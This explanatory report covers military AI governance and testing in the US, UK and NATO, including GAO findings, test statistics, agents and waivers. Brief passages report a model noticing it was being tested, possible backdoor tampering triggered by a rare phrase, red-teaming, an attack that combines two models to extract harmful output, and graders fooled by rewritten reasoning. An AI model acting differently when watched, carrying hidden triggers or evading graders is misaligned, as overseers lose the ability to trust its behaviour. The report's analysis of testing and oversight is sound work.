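The department's 2020 ethical principles apply to all its AI, including office chatbots. They call for AI to be:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain accountable for the system.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
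- **Reliable:** the system has defined uses, and the department tests it for them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off.

The principles don't set pass marks. The "reliable" principle, for example, requires testing but doesn't specify an error rate. In 2022 the department published a plan to put the principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes the plan as having 64 "lines of effort" spread across many offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, added a Responsible AI toolkit in 2023. The toolkit helps project teams apply the principles at each stage of development, record risks and find suitable tests. Teams can generally ignore this guidance unless their own command or a contract requires them to use it.

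GAO's evidence suggests that the principles have had a limited effect on individual projects. In summer 2025, it surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

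Understaffing is part of the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO found that CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many of the most sensitive systems run.

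### Testing instructions and the software pathway

The Defense Department's instructions on test and evaluation require program offices to plan tests early and show that a system works for its users in realistic conditions. DoD Instruction 5000.89 (2020) covers testing in general. Instruction 5000.87 (2020) governs the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for developing and buying custom software. Under the pathway, a program writes a test strategy before development starts, then builds, tests and releases the software in repeated short cycles.

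In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether this process works for AI. They imagined software that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and that has to run near the front line with poor communications. They worked through the pathway's planning stage as if they were the program office, checking at each point whether they could tell from the department's documents what to do. They repeated the exercise with ordinary flight-planning software to separate problems specific to AI from those that affect all software.

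They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave direct instructions, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if it was missing.

| Issue | Rating for the targeting program | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Rules for recording where training data came from and how well people labeled it |
| Testing | Explicit | Nothing major, if the program also uses CDAO's AI guidance |
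| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining the model |
| Human oversight | Partial | Standard decision criteria and points for review |

The "explicit" rating for testing depends on CDAO's supplementary AI testing documents. These cover how to set acceptance criteria for a model whose output varies and how to find the conditions in which it stops working well. The two core instructions contain little on either subject. A program office that overlooks the CDAO documents could test the targeting model much like the flight planner, for which the core instructions were generally enough.

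The study is limited because one analyst assigned all the ratings and the program was imaginary. Its results show what the documents contain, not how real offices behave. Its list of principal documents also leaves out DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so the study may understate the official guidance for programs that undergo such testing.

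The White House memo also gave defense and intelligence leaders until October 3, 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. That requirement could eventually change how programs test AI, but it did not amend either instruction.

### Which rules apply to a chatbot

| Rule | Office chatbot | Targeting decision aid | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Rarely | If it could contribute to a mishap | Yes |
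| Legal review of weapons | No | Usually only as part of a weapon | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Only as part of a weapon | Yes |
| Ethical principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T&E instructions | Only if an acquisition program buys or develops it | Usually | Yes |

Software that suggests targets to a human operator is the hardest to classify. If it is part of a missile launcher, the whole launcher can count as a semi-autonomous weapon under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The same software on a headquarters computer may count as an intelligence tool, even if officers send its suggestions to a missile unit minutes later. The risk to civilians can be similar, but fewer rules apply to the headquarters version.

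The T&E instructions can also fail to cover chatbots because of how the military buys them. Lugo and Davis note that the department often gets generative AI by licensing commercial platforms, such as its GenAI.mil service, instead of running a development program.

### The 2024 framework for national security AI

In October 2024 the Biden administration tried to fill the gap in rules for AI that is not a weapon. It issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, which the civilian rules exempt. It banned some uses and required safety measures for others.

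Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political views from biometric data alone. They also could not remove human involvement from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Some bans were conditional, so an agency could, for instance, use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only if it had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw it.

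The framework's "high-impact" category was similar to the civilian one, but also covered decisions that could seriously affect national security. One example was identifying people in real time from biometric data alone to take military action against them. Agencies had to assess, test and monitor such systems much as civilian agencies must under M-25-21, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these duties.

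The June 2026 White House memo "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under the 2024 memorandum, so it has almost certainly lost its force, although the new memo does not name it. Some of the conduct the framework banned remains illegal under other laws. Other bans, such as the one on inferring political views from biometric data, went further than existing law in at least some situations.

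The new memo sets broader goals. National security AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it and respect civil liberties. The memo also calls for removing vendors' ability to disable or change a system without government approval, which it treats as a threat. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the government to turn these goals into contract requirements. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC argues that the memo "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

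The memo ordered a replacement policy for September 3, 2026. The policy must include reporting requirements and be as consistent with M-25-21 as is "appropriate". Under that wording, it could restore most of the 2024 safety measures or very few of them. The policy does not appear to be public, and a further annex to the memo is classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell which uses are now prohibited.

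### How the January memo redefined "responsible AI"

Before 2026, the department used "Responsible AI" to mean following its 2020 ethical principles so that people could trust its systems. The Department of War's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 gives the term a different emphasis. Its section on Responsible AI does not mention those principles. It rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful" answers, and vendor usage policies that might limit lawful military work. It also orders that AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" terms.

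The memo made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI and gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for it. Such benchmarks might usefully reveal a biased intelligence summary, but a model can be politically neutral and still fail when sensor data is poor. The memo's section on responsible AI sets no similar criterion for reliability, bias against particular groups or the ability to switch a system off.

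The memo also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" usually means how well a system's behavior matches its developers' or users' intentions, but the memo doesn't define the word, and it could instead mean agreement among offices.

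The memo did not repeal the ethical principles or Directive 3000.09, and GAO's October report still describes Responsible AI as how the department implements the principles. But the memo required CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with its orders. This could affect the AI testing documents that Lugo and Davis relied on for their "explicit" rating, because CDAO wrote them and the study's list of documents dates from November 2025. A program manager who reads the principles and the memo together may reasonably conclude that both apply and that a delay for testing now needs a stronger justification.

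### What Congress has added

A secretary can change department policy with a signature, but only Congress can repeal a statute. For example, the department's new board for removing barriers can waive only non-statutory requirements. Congress sets many of the statutory requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense policy law that it passes every year.

The fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025, shortly before the department's leadership gave ethical principles less prominence in the memo. Section 1533 requires a department-wide team to create a standard way of assessing AI models, covering their performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The level of assessment must reflect the risk of the model's final use.

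The team has until June 1, 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until January 1, 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system is "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used only for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. For example, a targeting model with 40 expert users might not need an assessment, even though a popular office chatbot would. The act also leaves the department to set its own performance standards.

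Other sections of the 2026 act address narrower risks:

- **Section 1513** requires a framework to protect AI systems from theft, tampering and poisoned training data. The department must apply it to contractors, but must also consider the cost of slowing AI development.
- **Section 1535** creates a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, including ways to keep people in control of decisions. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.
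- **Section 1061** requires the department to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the department had set up the section 1535 committee, which was due in April. The act doesn't require a public announcement, so the committee may exist, but it has no dedicated staff or budget.

Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. That version would put the directive's review process and its "appropriate levels of human judgment" rule into law. It would also require ways for operators to intervene or take manual control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a department database of failures and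 near misses. One provision would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would restore part of the 2024 framework in a more permanent form.

The House version is less detailed. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

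The Senate text would give AI testing duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently oversees realistic testing of major weapons. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress accepted both, the office would have to test more AI with much less money.

### Britain and NATO

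Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including chatbots and other office software. Major defense organizations must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. This resembles the system for accepting risk in the American standard MIL-STD-882E, but it also covers harms such as unfair treatment, which the American risk grid does not measure.

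British safety practice also relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. For the drone-defense gun, the British army would need to explain why the whole system was safe enough at that base, taking into account its sensors, crew training and nearby air traffic. If the army moved the gun to a busy port, the argument might no longer hold. The American grid can cover the same hazards, but it rates each one separately.

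A safety case can still be wrong. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers could make a similar mistake by treating a model's good record in civilian use as proof that it will work in combat.

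British and American policies are similarly vague about human control. JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, that compares the standards. Wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. Britain is a party to the 1977 protocol, so both the treaty and national policy require it to review new weapons.

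NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in 2021. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the American principles and, like them, set no error rates and require no tests. NATO members buy most of their own equipment, and the alliance has no regulator that can block a national purchase.

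In 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and governments check whether a project follows the principles. The alliance's 2024 AI strategy also called for a shared network for testing AI. A common certificate could save vendors from proving the same things to many governments. NATO could also require it for systems it buys for its own commands, such as the version of Palantir's Maven it bought in 2025. Certification does not yet appear to be a general condition of sale to NATO or its members.

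### Where defense rules are stricter and looser

Defense rules are stricter for weapons and other dangerous equipment. Makers of medical devices use risk grids much like MIL-STD-882E's, but the manufacturer usually decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the US military, a government official must decide, and greater risks require more senior officials. An official at the benefits agency from the earlier example must also accept the claims tool's remaining risk in writing, but M-25-21 does not require a more senior official when the harm is more severe.

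The military also expects testing to show that a weapon works while a capable opponent tries to defeat it. Hospitals, which test software on messy records, and benefits agencies, which can test it on old claims, don't normally have to show this. Many autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from some of the most senior defense officials, while civilian buyers don't need equivalent approval within their own organizations.

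For chatbots and decision aids, civilian rules are often stricter than defense rules. A benefits agency must disclose its claims tool and offer claimants human review where appropriate. People whom an intelligence tool wrongly flags usually can't get such a review and may never learn that the tool exists. Some of that difference is unavoidable in military work, but the need for secrecy doesn't explain why four of the ten projects in GAO's survey had identified no operational risks.

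Britain has reduced this imbalance by applying one policy to all its military AI. The United States adopted a similar policy for high-impact uses in 2024 and then withdrew it. Unless the replacement policy restores those duties, a military command's targeting aid may have to meet fewer AI-specific requirements than a civilian agency's claims tool.

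## How testing differs in practice

Before a commercial release, a frontier lab mostly tests for severe dangers that could arise with any customer, while the military tests whether a system works in a particular mission. Neither process necessarily measures everyday errors, such as leaving a drug allergy out of a patient's summary.

### Testing before a commercial release

A lab starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which estimate how much a model could help a malicious user if its safeguards failed, so labs often run them on a version without refusal training. To assess the risk from biological weapons, specialists write questions about the hardest steps in making a pathogen, or the lab compares how well novices plan the work with and without the model. To assess hacking, testers have the model attack practice networks. Testers also measure the length of the tasks the model can complete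 alone, because people may find it harder to control a model that can work unsupervised for days.

The lab then tests the safeguards. Staff and hired experts, known as red teamers, try to trick the model into helping with forbidden tasks. Automated tests measure its refusal rate, the share of requests it declines, which should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If the model reaches a danger threshold in the lab's published framework, the lab is supposed to add stronger protections before release.

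Labs summarize the results in a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages. Some cards include unflattering findings. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported that the model sometimes remarked that a conversation looked like a test. This makes its good behavior in other tests weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Labs also give some outsiders early access to their models. The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials may have classified knowledge about these risks that the labs lack. Outsiders can find problems that the lab missed. But the lab usually decides who gets access, to which version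 and for how long, and the testers normally can't stop a release.

Even well-funded labs make mistakes in testing AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programs in July 2026. It treats these failures as a sign that AI testing in general is still largely improvised, with few engineering standards behind it.

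### Government access before release

Labs have sometimes involved the US government before a release. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in spring 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It later gave government partners access.

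A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

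That description is partly fair, because a lab now has reason to fear losing its market if it declines to cooperate. But a licensing system normally tells companies what evidence they need. A medical device maker can look up what the Food and Drug Administration expects, while AI labs have no published pass mark. In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

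### Developmental and operational testing

Defense tests are designed around the system's mission. Suppose the Army adds a frontier model to the command post of the drone-defense gun from the previous section. The model sorts sensor reports and recommends which alarms the crew should check first. In developmental testing, engineers feed it recorded data, count the drones it misses and fix what they can. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the whole system against decoys and jamming, and testers measure whether the unit can still protect the base. A model that answers nearly every question correctly could fail this test if its advice arrives too late.

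For major programs, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the operational test plan and reports independently on the results. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failed tests. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). A program manager under pressure to deliver therefore isn't the only source of information about whether a weapon works.

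In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limits it to 30 civilian positions. The memo cites an internal review as justification, which found that the office had redundant functions that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery. The office had 94 staff before the cut, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The lawmakers' letter gives a starting figure of 126 civilians because it counts authorized positions, some of which were probably vacant.

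The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the department's raw test data. Staff told government auditors that they lacked access to the central database for about two months.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers the effects of the reorganization. The number of programs DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed. Remaining staff said they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know well. The lawmakers, who oppose the cuts, cite GAO's figures and quote its conclusion that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

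DOT&E also oversees few of the programs that use faster buying routes. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for prototyping and fielding weapons quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests.

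DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for test facilities, procedures and staff that can keep pace with AI and autonomy. That will be difficult because DOT&E has only about a quarter of its former civilian positions. The cut probably matters little for office chatbots, since DOT&E concentrates on weapon programs. It matters more for weapons that contain AI models. The armed services still test these weapons, but with less independent checking.

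### How the department tested Claude

A lawsuit produced a rare public account of how the department tests a frontier model. Anthropic sued after the department designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier. It won most of its claims in August 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new model before approving it for operational use. They checked the model's security, gave it prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with people's answers and with baseline results from models.

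Anthropic's only role in these evaluations was to respond to the department's feedback and requests. This independence is an advantage over the commercial route, where the lab designs most of the tests and publishes the results itself. The department can also base its prompts on missions it can't describe to a vendor. But Anthropic knows more about how its models tend to fail, so testers working separately may miss a weakness the company already knows about.

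The account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the department could catch a tampered model. But the government relied on the same account in its own arguments and offered no evidence against it, so the testing very likely took place. The court order does not establish how good the testing was, since it does not include the number of prompts, the pass mark or the error rate.

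The department had argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. The judge noted that the department had not explained in its record why its own testing would fail to find hidden biases. Testing with ordinary prompts could miss some tampering, such as harmful behavior that appears only after a rare phrase. But this is true of any vendor's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

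| | Commercial release | Claude on defense networks | Major weapon program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The lab and outsiders it invites | The department and cloud providers | The program office, then operational testers |
| What they look for | Severe misuse and loss of control | Security and performance on the department's tasks | Whether troops can complete the mission |
| Who normally approves use | The lab | The department | Senior defense officials |

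Test results for Claude stayed relevant partly because a deployed model does not learn from use and Anthropic cannot alter it remotely. To upgrade it, the department has to install a newly trained model and test again. It is therefore fairly easy to know which results apply to which model, but only if the model has no lasting memory and its tools do not change.

### Why agents strain both methods

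An agent is a model connected to tools, and often to persistent memory, so it can carry out multi-step tasks. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense launched Agent Network, which uses agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could justify confidence in such a system.

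They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They then compared the assumptions with seven properties of agents:

- **Persistent memory:** the agent keeps information between sessions and when operators change shifts.
- **Flexible objectives:** it changes its priorities as the situation changes.
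- **Expanding connections:** it can gain tools and data sources after certification.
- **Open-ended actions:** it can take actions that its designers never listed.
- **Active information seeking:** it selects which sources to consult.
- **Accumulated randomness:** small variations in early steps affect later ones.
- **Delegation:** it divides work among other agents.

They found eight assumptions behind the established methods and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

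| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can group similar behavior and test a sample from each group | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its sources while it works |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | A new ally's system joins after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variations spread, and memory carries over between trials |
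| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters the agent's behavior while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and testers can't tell whether it has adapted well or misread its orders |
| Tests of each component help predict the whole system | Separate supply and strike plans are both sound but assume different timetables |
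| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

Testers can collect plenty of results from an agent, but those results are a weaker guide to how it will behave in the field. A program could therefore complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting that behavior.

Commercial testing has the same problem, because a system card mainly describes the lab's model, not every agent that customers build with it. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment involved deliberate misuse, not a command system, but it illustrates why testing each part separately can be misleading.

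Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims. A program could certify an agent for one role under stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes within one region. Testers would examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behavior varies when they repeat a task. Software could check certain actions against fixed rules and block violations. But many of these methods are new, and nobody has validated them in military command systems.

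The study does not assess remedies for the weakness in human supervision, because that would require experiments with operators. This is an important omission for the military, whose policies rely heavily on human judgment as a safeguard. The study also infers the weaknesses from documents instead of tests of real agents, and classified programs may have solved some of them. It is therefore good evidence of gaps in publicly documented methods but can't show how often military agents fail.

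### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Army wants to be 95% confident that the command-post model gives a dangerously wrong recommendation less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have been even less likely to produce no failures. This bound is approximately 3/*n*.

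| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740. Testers also have to choose the number of trials in advance, because the 95% figure no longer holds if they continue until the results look good enough.

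A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can be too high. The Defense Department intends its GenAI.mil service for about three million people. If a tenth of them sent one request a day, there would be 300 failures a day at that rate. Errors also accumulate over the steps of an agent's task. If each step of a 50-step task has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, about 5% of tasks will contain at least one. Testers should therefore count failures over whole tasks.

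Real trials are often not independent. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. If a model handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. To estimate the equivalent number of independent trials, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. If none failed, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 180, and they would need 16,500 trials to reach the original target. They would also need earlier data to estimate the correlation, because they can't estimate it from a test without failures.

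An agent's memory also makes testing harder, because earlier trials affect later ones. Testers can erase the memory after each trial, but then they aren't testing the agent that soldiers will use after weeks of operation. It would be better to start each trial with a different realistic history, but someone has to create those histories.

Realistic tests take even more time and labor. A computer can run 3,000 short prompts in hours. If each trial is a two-hour exercise with a trained crew, 3,000 trials take 6,000 hours, and nine crews would have to work day and night to finish within 30 days. Simulations take less time and labor, but someone has to make the simulated sensors, crews and enemies realistic.

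Someone also has to decide whether each trial succeeded. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 3,000 trials takes one person 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks. AI graders are much faster but can be wrong. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

An enemy makes the calculation even less reliable, because the 3/*n* rule applies only to situations like those the testers sampled. If one input in 1,000 makes the model overlook a drone, an enemy who finds that input can use it in every attack. Military testers therefore also need red teams to search for weak points, but if the teams find none, that result does not show how often the model will fail.

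### The 30-day target

In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War ordered its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

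The motive for the target is reasonable. The memo describes new models as "smarter and more robust", and soldiers who wait a year for an upgrade may be using a less reliable product in the meantime. Much of the delay may also be unrelated to safety tests. Faster network approvals or better-prepared contracts could save months without removing any trials.

Thirty days is enough time to run thousands of automated prompts, so it could be enough to test an office chatbot that drafts memos. It is very short for a targeting agent, as the example of nine crews shows. The 30 days must also cover security checks, installation and any repairs, and each repair may require more tests. The work starts again with the next model, though testers can reuse scenarios and concentrate on what has changed.

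If the June framework gave defense testers a model 30 days before release, they would have up to 60 days in total to test it. But the order doesn't guarantee that much time, and a lab may still be changing its model shortly before release. Military users may also receive a different version that testers would have to check separately, such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers.

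The department could also prepare its tests in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a shared set of military benchmarks, with tests before a contract award and after deployment. It notes that the department lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. Congress has since required a common framework for assessing models, but the deadline is June 2027, about 17 months after the department set its 30-day target.

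The memo's performance measures favor speed. Officials must report each month on how quickly the department's priority AI projects deploy new capabilities. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The effect on missions could include harm from errors, but the memo does not require anyone to report a failure rate.

### Can field testing replace earlier testing?

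The memo calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which soldiers use AI early and developers respond to their feedback within days. Supporters can reasonably argue that real users encounter situations that testers did not anticipate. Field use also produces large samples quickly, since a popular chatbot could handle 3,000 requests within minutes. Richard and colleagues agree that testers can get some evidence about agents only after deployment, because an agent's memory and connections change during use.

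Field testing works best when errors are visible and easy to correct. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a familiar report can notice a mistake and fix it. Even then, complaints undercount errors. If users notice and report only one error in five, 15,000 uses without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 3,000 carefully checked trials.

The argument is much weaker when one error can kill someone. Suppose a targeting aid makes a dangerous error once in every 300 uses. Over 3,000 uses in the field, the department should expect about ten such errors. In a simulation, these errors would delay the program, while in combat some of them might lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops. Earlier testing lets the department discover a bad failure rate without that harm.

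Some evidence about how well a military system works also comes only after a war starts. In peacetime, soldiers may use a targeting aid often in exercises but never against an enemy trying to deceive it. An opponent has good reason to save its best jamming and decoys for a real conflict. Months of successful peacetime use could therefore make soldiers confident in the aid just before conditions change.

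A staged approach would keep most of the benefits of field testing. After basic trials, an agent could run alongside human staff without influencing their decisions, while testers compare its recommendations with what the staff do. It could then advise on reversible matters, such as supply schedules, before anyone uses it to help select targets. Richard and colleagues suggest that the department also keep a frozen copy of the certified agent and give it the same inputs as the deployed agent, which would show whether the deployed agent's behavior had drifted. They recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and assigning responsibility for any remaining uncertainty.

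Continuous testing requires someone to examine the results and stop the system if the results are bad. The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts have not agreed on how often to retest a deployed model. The vendor may be unable to help. For example, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts to Claude Gov or the risk scores that its monitoring software records. The department has to do this work itself, yet some officials in GAO's survey of AI projects did not know whether anyone would do it.

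## Waivers for urgent need

Most of these requirements have some exception for emergencies. A waiver is an official decision to let a system proceed without meeting a stated requirement. It can be sensible when troops are under attack and a partly tested defense is available. In the US military, no single waiver covers every requirement because different officials control different ones. An urgent program may therefore need several permissions, some of which only postpone the work needed to meet a requirement.

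### How an urgent request moves through the system

Suppose small drones are attacking an American base, and its commander wants the AI-controlled gun from the earlier example six months before testing ends. The commander sends a request through the combatant command, the headquarters responsible for the region. The request must show that leaving the need unmet could cause deaths or the failure of a critical mission. If the Joint Staff agrees, it designates the need a "joint urgent operational need". Each armed service has a similar procedure for its own requests.

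An acquisition official then approves a product and a shortened test plan. DoD Instruction 5000.81 (2019) governs urgent purchases of equipment that can reach troops in less than two years. Testers might skip trials in varied weather and concentrate on whether the gun hits drones and avoids hitting friendly aircraft. They report what they could not test, and the official decides whether to send the gun anyway. Within about a year of fielding, the service is supposed to decide whether to retire the gun, keep it for the current operation only, or make it a regular program.

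The gun's known hazards need a separate decision. If the device that stops it from firing at friendly helicopters isn't ready, the Army's top acquisition official must still decide whether to accept the High risk under MIL-STD-882E. Because the standard allows officials to accept High risks, this acceptance isn't technically a waiver.

Some testing and contracting rules are statutes, which Defense Department officials cannot set aside on their own. In 2002 Congress created an exception called rapid acquisition authority. The secretary of defense must first state in writing that a shortfall in equipment has caused or is likely to cause combat casualties. The secretary can then waive laws on testing, setting requirements and awarding contracts, but not laws that impose civil or criminal penalties. Testers must still carry out a quick operational assessment and report any deficiencies, although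 a bad result need not stop deployment. The secretary must notify Congress within 15 days, and the purchase must move to the normal process within two years.

### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

The gun is probably exempt from the senior review of autonomous weapons, so it needs no waiver. A drone that searches for and attacks enemy radars on its own would normally need the review.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Only four officials may request a waiver: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy, for acquisition and sustainment, and for research and engineering. These officials also conduct the reviews, so a program manager who wants a waiver has to persuade one of the reviewers to request it.

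The waiver covers the two rounds of senior approval and the checklist that the reviewers use, but not the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review. The radar-hunting drone would still need realistic tests and a legal review. The main loss would be an independent check on the program's work, because senior officials would no longer have to verify that the tests were rigorous enough, given the harm an unintended attack could cause.

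The directive does not define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts. The law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also sets no maximum duration, but it requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each waiver, describe the weapon, explain the reasons and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

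Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, but it is unclear whether anyone has used it. In 2019 a department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. The spokesperson's wording fits the first explanation better, which would mean the directive's definitions and exemptions had kept more weapons out of the review than waivers had.

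### Faster authorizations to operate

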